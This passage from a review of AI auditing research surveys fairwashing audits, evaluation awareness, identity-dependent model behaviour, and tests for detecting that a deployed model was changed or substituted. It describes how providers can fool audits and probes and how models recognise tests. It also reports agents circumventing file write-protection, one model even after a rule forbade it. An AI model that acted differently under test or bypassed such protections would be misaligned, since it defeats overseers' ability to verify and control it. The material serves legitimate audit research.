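Even if the provider never recognises a control (*q* = 1), 20 controls have only about a 9.5% chance of catching it if it changes two of 400 answers, since 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095. Raising that chance to 50% would take about 140 controls, more than a third of the audit.

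The formula also assumes that an honest system always gives the same answer to the same question. A language model may not, so a single mismatch proves little about a hosted assistant. The auditor has to show that mismatches happen more often than chance would explain, which requires still more controls.

### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop the provider from learning which questions the auditor will check. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to those answers. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers through private information retrieval, which looks up database entries without revealing which ones. In the version they use, the auditor sends an encrypted list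 with a 1 at the position of the wanted column and 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table of answers by this list, which it cannot read, and the auditor decrypts the result. A lookup in a 128-mebibyte database took about 28 milliseconds.

The provider can still change answers, but it can't aim the changes at the audited questions or alter its answers later. If it reduced the difference in the candidate set to exactly ε, the auditor's random subset would still exceed ε about half the time. To pass more reliably, the provider has to overcorrect. Godinot and colleagues prove that

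⌈(|*d*| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/*n*_min)) · *N*_min⌉

changes are enough to pass with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *d* is the difference in the candidate set and *N*_min is the size of the smaller group there. This is a number that suffices, so a clever provider might manage with fewer. With 200 people per group in the audit and a 95% chance of passing, the square-root term is about 0.21, which is more than many auditors would tolerate as a difference in the first place. The provider then can't achieve the full safety margin, and its best option is to remove the difference entirely.

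Godinot and colleagues used real datasets to work out what this would mean for a provider that recognises a fifth of the control questions and needs to hide half of its unfairness. The table gives three of their results, with 20 control questions in each audit.

| Dataset and groups | Changes, known questions | Changes, hidden questions | Caught, known questions | Caught, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
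| COMPAS reoffending data, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The provider has to change about four times as many answers, but the chance of catching it at best barely doubles. The chance that control questions catch the provider depends on the share of answers it changes, and making the candidate set twice as large as the audit doesn't affect that share. The chance rises because the provider overcorrects, removing the whole difference in these three cases instead of half. A provider willing to accept an even chance of passing could skip the overcorrection, and would then be about as hard to catch as before.

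The method also needs a lot of cooperation from the provider, which has to answer the whole candidate set, commit to its answers and run the retrieval software. In practice, a regulator would have to require this. A researcher with an ordinary API account can't use the method. Because the provider knows the candidate set, it can make the model behave well on those questions and differently on others. In a test of refusals, it could pass all the candidates through a stricter safety filter than its customers get, without knowing which answers the auditor will read. Running the model on encrypted questions would prevent this, but Godinot and colleagues think it takes too much computation for now.

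### Why one source of answers is not enough

An auditor who sees only what the provider's audit interface returns can't detect a manipulation that passes the test, as Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. The provider knows the questions and the standard. If its real model meets the standard, it sends the real answers. Otherwise, it looks for a set of answers that would pass. If there is none, every provider fails the test, including honest ones, so the test can't show that anyone complies. If there is one, the provider sends it, and the auditor receives answers that a compliant system could have given, however many questions it asks through that interface.

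Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found the same thing by experiment. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's answer to a different input. They trained detectors to spot these false answers and measured their AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. Detectors given only the final answers scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to its last and first internal layers added another 0.06 and 0.05. These classifiers are much smaller than a commercial assistant, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over. The failure of detectors given only final answers is more general, because it agrees with the proof.

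Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend comparing the audit interface with a second source that the provider does not tailor to the auditor, such as the service that ordinary users see. If the auditor can match every item exactly, one mismatch exposes the provider. Usually the match is imperfect, so the auditor has to estimate how often the two sources would disagree if the provider were honest. In their simulation, a model uses US census data to predict who has a high income. Its rate of favourable predictions for women is 24% of the rate for men, and the standard requires 80%. The provider can appear to meet the standard by reversing about 32% of the unfavourable answers for women on the audit interface. The auditor has only first names from the second source and guesses gender from them with 94.2% accuracy. If 127 of the 750 questions are cross-checks, the auditor catches the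 manipulation 70% of the time.

Someone other than the provider has to estimate how often honest sources normally disagree. Otherwise, the provider can claim that this rate is high enough to explain all the mismatches. This is difficult in practice for hosted assistants, because an API and a chat product can differ for innocent reasons, such as a system prompt, and the provider knows most about those reasons.

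### What an auditor can learn from known answers

An auditor can also compare the provider's answers with the correct ones. A provider that changes answers to look fair will make some of them wrong, so an unusual number of errors is suspicious. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works only if the auditor's reference data are private. A provider that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can choose answers that are both plausible and fair.

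Private data aren't always enough either. In experiments with celebrity photographs and US employment data, where auditors had up to 5,000 labelled examples, the provider could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Using more examples reduced the amount it could hide to zero in only one of the four plotted cases, where the model had to tell whether a person was smiling. On harder tasks even honest providers' models make many mistakes, so a dishonest provider can pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

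This method works poorly for refusals. A provider that hides violations replaces harmful answers with refusals, which are the correct responses to harmful requests. The manipulation therefore makes the system look more accurate, and a list of correct answers can't reveal it. A crude filter might also refuse harmless requests, so including some in the test could expose it. If the provider singles out only the harmful requests, this check would fail, and the auditor would have to find out what answers ordinary users get.

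### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer every question honestly and replace the model later. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a provider that may switch to any model of the same type, as long as it gives the same answers to the audited questions. If the answers changed, the auditor could detect the switch by repeating the questions.

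They ask how far the difference between two groups could move after such a switch. If the type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the range of possible differences is

2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀)

where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares of all possible inputs from each group that the auditor has tested. With no audit the range is 2, because the difference can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Testing a tenth of all possible inputs from each group reduces it only to 1.8. The formula contains the number of questions but not their content, so no clever choice of questions can do better than random sampling. A similar limit holds for models that can match any answers on a limited set of questions while staying accurate elsewhere.

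An audit of a language model covers practically none of the possible inputs, so in the worst case the audited answers put no useful limit on how a replacement model behaves on other inputs. Few providers would build a replacement to exploit this, but sending the same probes every week has a similar weakness, because the system can keep passing them while its behaviour changes everywhere else. A provider that keeps logs has a record of every probe the checker has sent. Fixed probes are still useful for comparing versions, but if the provider is dishonest, only new probes provide fresh evidence.

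### When the model recognises who is asking

A model's behaviour can depend on the user even if the provider has not arranged this. Some products give the model information that identifies the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes the e-mail address of the user's Anthropic account in the text the model reads. In an August 2026 study published by the research organisation Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether such information changes what the model does.

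The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the US public. Each identity came with an e-mail address, a folder name and a short note about the user's background. For every identity, a model worked on the same set of about 100 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose an action in a dilemma and state how confident it was that it would really act that way, to estimate its chance of solving difficult exam questions, to grade other answers, and to respond to borderline harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks.

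On average the differences were small. With well-known people in AI, the model's stated confidence in its own actions was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general public. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 percentage points lower, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused outright about the same share of borderline requests.

Some individuals made a larger difference. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points. It treated borderline requests with suspicion 7.3 points less often than usual and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. When the user was Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of language models, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results describe how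 a model reacts to a name and are not evidence about the person.

A checker who counted only outright refusals would have missed most of these differences. A checker who judged whether the user got the information could have reached different conclusions from different accounts, even with the same model and requests. With only about 100 borderline requests per identity, the measured refusal rate varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so a checker comparing two accounts at that scale couldn't reliably detect a shift of one or two points.

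Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families, but only on grading and predicting their own behaviour, and with only one well-known researcher, Askell. They compared her name with those of two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary Gmail users. Relative to the Gmail users, her name lowered stated confidence in 22 of the 24 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Grades also fell in nearly all the models. The comparison may understate the effect in other families, because the names with the most influence differ between models. When the researchers tested all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, produced the largest shifts, and Askell ranked 45th.

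Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less useful way to notice that the user's identity has affected its behaviour. The user's identity came up in 64% of GLM-4.6's reasoning traces and 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but in less than 3% of those from the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The shifts in behaviour did not shrink as the mentions became rarer. For Claude Sonnet, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit some mentions. But most of the shift in confidence remained when they turned reasoning off, so at least part of the effect doesn't depend on what the model writes before answering.

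### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers can measure it by showing the model a conversation and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench*, a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For each of 12 models, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two kinds of transcript apart.

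The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. An AUROC of 0.89 means that Opus 4.6 rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 89% of the time. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest, and all three companies have since released newer models.

The scores depend on the method. Using one fixed set of questions for all the models lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. The choice of real conversations also mattered, because every model judged those with Claude to be more like real use. More importantly, the benchmark measures how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, and they don't measure whether it would act on what it noticed.

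*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. It cites studies in which models that mentioned a test unprompted also refused more and got better safety scores. That link alone doesn't show that noticing the test caused the refusals. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

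Researchers can check whether a model's awareness of a test changes its behaviour by altering its internal activations to strengthen or weaken that awareness. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes individual cases with opposite results. In one, the model stopped mentioning a test but still refused the request. In another, the same kind of change led it to carry out a harmful task that it had previously refused. Awareness of a test also sometimes led the model to carry out a harmful task because its reasoning treated the scenario as hypothetical.

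This variation may depend partly on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models are more likely to comply when their reasoning frames the situation as a test of capabilities. It argues that a single figure for how often a model mentions tests is misleading, because different framings have different effects. Evaluation awareness could therefore raise a measured violation rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. There is no standard correction, so a checker would have to send the same requests in two forms, one easier to recognise as a test than the other, and compare the results.

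Access to a model's internals may help with this, but it does not guarantee success. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to tell from internal activations whether a language model's reply was a lie. With full access and the most training data, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds.

### Making probes harder to recognise

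The simplest precaution is to vary the accounts. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest that auditors who use the public service change their network addresses and imitate ordinary users, which makes it harder for the provider to single them out. Using several unremarkable identities also reduces the risk that one name influences the model. The names that matter differ between models, so a checker can't rely on avoiding a fixed list. Stating one's profession is worse than having a recognisable name. When Zhong and colleagues told Claude that the user tests it for misaligned behaviour, its confidence in its own actions fell, and under some of the invented identities its reasoning discussed the evaluation in as many as 48% of responses.

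Varied accounts hide who is asking, but the wording of a question may still reveal that it is a test. Test questions often come from researchers or other models, and they can be much more uniform than what real users write. AISI's *RealityTest* shows how much this matters for a simple claim, that an AI system will say it is an AI when asked. AISI asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out, and collected 3,152 written or spoken questions in five languages. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked whether the other speaker was married, suggested a video call or requested a cupcake recipe.

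AISI put these questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models in realistic scenarios. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in whether a model disclosed that it was an AI, while the model explained 10–18%. Even on direct questions, disclosure rates among the text models ranged from 8% to 92%. A checker with a narrow set of questions could therefore rank two models in the wrong order. The scenario also affected disclosure. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt reduced every model's disclosure rate to between 3% and 27%.

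RealityTest strongly supports using questions from real people, but mainly because they cover more of what users say. AISI did not measure whether these questions made the models less likely to recognise a test. The approach is also harder to apply to dangerous requests. Ordinary volunteers can easily imagine wondering whether they are talking to a machine, but they are a poor guide to how someone planning a cyberattack would phrase a request.

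When an agent works through a long task, the surroundings can reveal a test as easily as the question can. An invented company with three files and an easy-to-find password doesn't look much like a real workplace. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead take a real session between a programmer and a coding agent from a public collection, cut it partway through, and have another AI model continue it, playing the user and the computer. This auditor model steers the session towards a situation that tests one behaviour, and a judge scores only what the tested agent does after the cut.

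The researchers ran 900 of these continuation audits, using 100 real sessions, three scenarios and three models. A judge model compared transcripts in pairs and chose the one that looked more real. When the other transcript was a different real session, it chose the continuation audit 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that the same auditor model built from scratch. The tested models never stated that they were in a test during the continuation audits, but appeared unsure in five of them. One of the 100 unmodified real sessions was also flagged.

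The low number of mentions is weaker evidence than the realism scores, since newer models can react to their situation without mentioning it. The realism scores are also limited, because they rest on only ten of the original sessions and the judge was the same model as the auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A tested model might also notice that it didn't write the earlier part of the session, since all the sessions came from Claude Code and none of the tested models was a Claude model. Lim and Neo didn't check whether this happened.

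The audits did reveal clear differences in behaviour. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be write-protected, and all three models tried to get around the protection in 87–94% of sessions. Lim and Neo then added a written rule against editing protected files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 sessions. A customer could use the same method, without the provider's help, to keep checking a claim that an agent obeys written restrictions.

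Realistic checks, however, don't always produce the situation they are meant to test. In some sessions where the agent was supposed to come across a colleague's password, it never ran a command that would have revealed it. The auditor model had been told to observe rather than provoke, so it didn't force the discovery. The checker can't tell from such a session whether the agent would have used the password, and counting it as a pass would make the violation rate look lower than it is. The checker has to record how often the opportunity arose and calculate the rate from those sessions alone, which leaves fewer useful probes for the same money.

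## Experiments on detecting that a deployed model has changed

A check after an audit can look for any difference in the system's outputs to test whether it is still the audited system. Testing whether it still behaves as claimed requires measuring the claimed property itself. As the examples of new hardware and retrained filters showed, the answer to one question doesn't settle the other.

### Comparing samples of text

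Because a model's answers vary by chance, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of many answers. One sample comes from the deployed model. The other comes from a reference, which can be a copy of the model on the checker's own computer or answers saved earlier from the same service. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match, and calculates

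distance = (average match within the reference sample) + (average match within the deployed sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the deployed model answers "yes" 90% of the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.5, two from the deployed model with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32. For two identical models it would be zero on average. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers between the samples to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

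Gao and colleagues tested whether they could detect changes they had made to five open models. They compressed some copies by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing, and made others add a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was weak only against the mildest compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

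In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 of the services. One service's answers were about as far from the reference as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. On a coding test, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

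### Ranking single answers

Sending the same prompts again and again could alert a provider. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once and take their prompts from real conversations. For each of 100 prompts, the checker also generates 100 answers from a trusted local copy of the model. The test scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) each chosen token stood, and then finds where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the service runs the same model, that rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between lowest and highest, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. A standard statistic measures any departure from this:

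ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest rank, written as a fraction from 0 to 1.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent some share of requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over shares from 0% to 100%. For a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, this average was between 0.86 and 0.90. It was much lower for quantised models.

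| Compression | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average 0.05 even if the model hadn't changed, so 8-bit compression went undetected in two of the three models. Gao and colleagues had reported good detection of 8-bit versions, but they used 250 answers instead of 100, longer answers and more random sampling. When Zhu and colleagues ran the equality test with only 100 answers, it didn't reliably detect 8-bit compression either. Their result therefore applies to tests with 100 requests and doesn't show that 8-bit compression is undetectable.

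The rank test flagged a harmless difference less often than the equality test did. One service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. The equality test flagged this service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. After the researchers restored the space, the equality test flagged it in 21%.

### Telling honest variation from substitution

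Honest companies also serve the same open model with different temperatures, which set how random the answers are, and may add penalties for repetition or a default system prompt. A test that compares a service with one exact reference may flag these differences. A checker who raises the threshold to avoid flagging honest services may then miss dishonest ones, especially if they replace only some of the answers. If a provider uses another model for a share *q* of requests, the distance in the equality test shrinks to *q*² times its full value. In the yes-or-no example, the distance is 0.32 if the other model answers every request, but 0.0032 if it answers 10% of them.

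*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how much power both older tests retain when adjusted to accept a range of ordinary settings. Its researchers simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers. With 200 requests, neither test detected the replacement in any of the main trials. These results are for adapted versions of the tests, run by the developers of a rival method.

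Their own method looks for individual answers that seem out of place. Using a local copy of the claimed model, the checker calculates a score for each answer:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, which is higher when the model assigns the token a lower probability. *H*ₜ is the expected surprisal at that point under the model's predicted probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. The checker picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, because a change in settings tends to shift all answers together. Answers from another model should still score high, so the test counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

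On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It did worst when the replacement was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served by its own developer with default settings. It never detected this replacement at 10%, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

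Setting the threshold also means deciding which differences matter. *API-TAIL* treats services that use 8-bit weights as honest, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted failure to notice 8-bit weights as a missed detection. A customer who relies on a published refusal rate may not care about such compression unless it affects refusals, and neither test measures whether it does. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) makes a similar choice in its method, which estimates what share of answers come from another model. The estimate was 4% after a small change in temperature and 53% after a complete replacement, a clear difference, although the true share after the replacement was 100%.

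All these tests except the equality test and the one in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* need the model's weights, so they don't work for closed models such as Claude or GPT. *KBF* (2026) addresses resellers that claim to pass requests on to a closed model's original developer. The checker asks the reseller's service and the developer's official one about facts at the edge of the model's knowledge, then compares which facts each can recall. The method detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, though that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. The method also can't show whether the official service has changed.

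### Watching a single token

Collecting long answers every hour is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that collecting one answer per prompt per hour for the equality test would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while their own method would cost $0.14. Their method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some services return along with the text.

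The checker sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and repeats this ten times. The test averages each token's log probability and compares the result with an earlier set of ten:

*S* = (1/*k*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|

where *ā*ᵢ and *b̄*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and *k* is the number of tokens. The averages are necessary because the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, since the hardware and the other requests processed at the same time affect the calculation. Shuffling the two sets again shows how large a difference chance produces. A single letter is enough because training a model for any purpose usually changes all its weights, and so slightly changes its response to everything. The yearly price pays for one request an hour, so a full set of ten takes ten hours to collect.

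Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Log-probability tracking reached an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the equality test and 0.878 for a set of multiple-choice questions that would cost $332 a year. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was much less sensitive to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

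The researchers then tracked 189 commercial services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without such details, it's unclear how many of the suspected changes affected anyone. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts numbers into text.

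The method's main limitation is access. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also block the method's cheap requests by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, published in February 2026, removed the need for log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most probable token every time, and a slight change to the model rarely affects the choice. The exceptions are what the researchers call border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by δ and the temperature is *T*, the model picks the one with the higher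 score with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ/*T*))

At *T* = 0.01, two tokens with equal scores each appear half the time. A change that separates their scores by only 0.05 makes one of them appear 99.3% of the time. The same change would have no visible effect on a prompt whose scores already differed by 1.

To find border inputs, the checker sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most of the services the researchers tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The checker saves 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then sends each input three times per check. Using several prompts prevents many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all be the same 25% of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only 0.1% of the time.

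This test had an AUROC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open models, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative reached 0.61 for about the same money. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial services, the new test found eight lasting changes. The changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of them, the redirection of a Mistral model to a different, larger one. About a quarter of the services in a wider search had no border inputs among the first 2,000 prompts. The test also fails if a model reasons before answering and the provider hides the reasoning, because the checker can't see the first token.

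| Test | What the checker needs | Requests per check | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | Reference answers | About 250 | Mixtures of two models |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | The model's weights | 100 | 8-bit compression |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | 200 | Some close relatives of the model |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the service | 10 | LoRA fine-tuning |
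| Border inputs | Text, at a temperature of zero | 15, after a search | Hidden reasoning |

### How providers can evade the tests

Cai and co-authors' 2025 study of model substitution, as summarised by Zhu and colleagues, showed several ways for a provider to escape detection. The provider can serve a compressed version that produces very similar text, replace the model at random for only some requests, or recognise questions from known benchmarks and answer those with the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis report that Cai and co-authors considered software tests alone unreliable against subtle substitution. *API-TAIL* has since made random replacement easier to detect, but only when the checker has the genuine weights.

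A provider could easily recognise a customer who sends "x" every hour and asks for one token, and return stored values. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would. That risk may deter a large company, but a checker who has to rule out deception can't rely on it. The rank test's prompts look like ordinary traffic, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knows the method and sends the genuine model only the requests most likely to reveal a difference.

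A provider can also tune a changed system to keep giving the old answers to the expected probes. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no probe-based method can defeat such a provider. Behavioural fingerprinting, their term for recognising a model by its answers, can reveal unintended changes but can't prove the model's identity to someone who suspects the provider. It also has to tolerate the normal variation in how a large service runs a model, which may be considerable, judging by their survey of OpenAI's configuration labels.

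### Proving which model answered

Attestation uses a signed record, rather than the model's answers, to show whether a deployed model has changed. In the version that uses secure hardware, the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed so that its operator can't alter the contents unnoticed. At start-up, the provider commits to a particular set of weights and serving configuration. The environment then uses its own key to sign each answer, and an attestation report ties that key to the exact software and hardware. A regulator can check the signature without seeing the weights. If the provider changes the committed configuration, the report changes too.

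The checker still has to trust that the hardware works as intended and that the provider set it up correctly. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the method gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. The report also covers only the components that the provider commits to. If a safety filter or request router runs elsewhere, the provider can change it while every signature from the model stays valid. Ristea and Mavroudis give no figure, but they expect deployment to be expensive because commercial use would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that AI services don't yet have.

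A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of secure hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model, such as a hash, and proves that the committed model produced a given answer without revealing its weights. These proofs are slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. By 2024, zkLLM could produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters, but Chauvin and colleagues note that this took several minutes, far too long for a busy service. Chauvin and colleagues describe TOPLOC, a 2025 method that needs much less computation because it checks compact hashes of the model's work. All these methods require the provider's cooperation.

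Even a perfect proof of identity would not show that the system behaves well, just as a matching firmware hash would not. The signature on an answer is equally valid whether the audited model refuses a request or gives a user instructions for an attack.

### Measuring whether behaviour has changed

Kaplan (October 2026) treats a test of behaviour as a measuring instrument that needs calibration. The test has three sets of probes. The first is the set of questions about human oversight described earlier. The second is equally large and covers self-interest, testing whether a model declines resources, access or independence beyond what its task needs. The third is 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Another language model labels each reply, and Kaplan calls the share of replies with the desired answer the aligned rate.

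Kaplan always compares two versions' replies to the same probes, so the difficulty of the probes cancels out. Many of the judge's errors also cancel out, as long as the judge makes the same errors on both versions.

Before looking for real changes, Kaplan measured how much results vary when the model has not changed. In this null test, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every probe twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, in either direction. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A 3-point fall in an aligned rate between two ordinary rounds of testing may therefore be only noise.

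Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). On self-interest, it was about 3 points for the most consistent model and 6.5 to 11 points for others. On harmful requests, the set closest to a claim about refusals, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better judge would barely help, because inconsistent labels caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

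Kaplan then changed two small open models by known amounts. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan trained copies of each model further on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was a copy trained only on correct answers, so the results show the effect of the harmful content rather than of further training in general. The table gives the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points.

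| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable change until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same versions of Qwen showed a change that grew steadily with the harmful share. The pattern was similar for new medical questions. After training on 75% harmful data, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2% of them with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. Kaplan also measured Qwen's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75% harmful data, this measure had moved 71% of the way to its value in the version trained only on harmful data.

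A short period of reasoning masked most of the change. In the version trained on 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model does not seem to have planned something harmful and then concealed it. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly affected direct answers, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text also seemed to reduce the drop, though by less. That would fit the first explanation, but the filler result is uncertain.

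When a model passes a test with reasoning on, the result is evidence only about that setting. Many operators shorten or turn off reasoning to save time and money, and the same weights may then behave very differently. OpenAI's practice of running its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting used in deployment is therefore a sensible precaution. An outside checker can do the same only if the service lets users control the setting.

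The choice of probes also matters, because a single safety score could stay steady while one particular claim fails. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the rate for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Harmless training can also break a claim about refusals. After training only on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original model's, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off was 31 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory.

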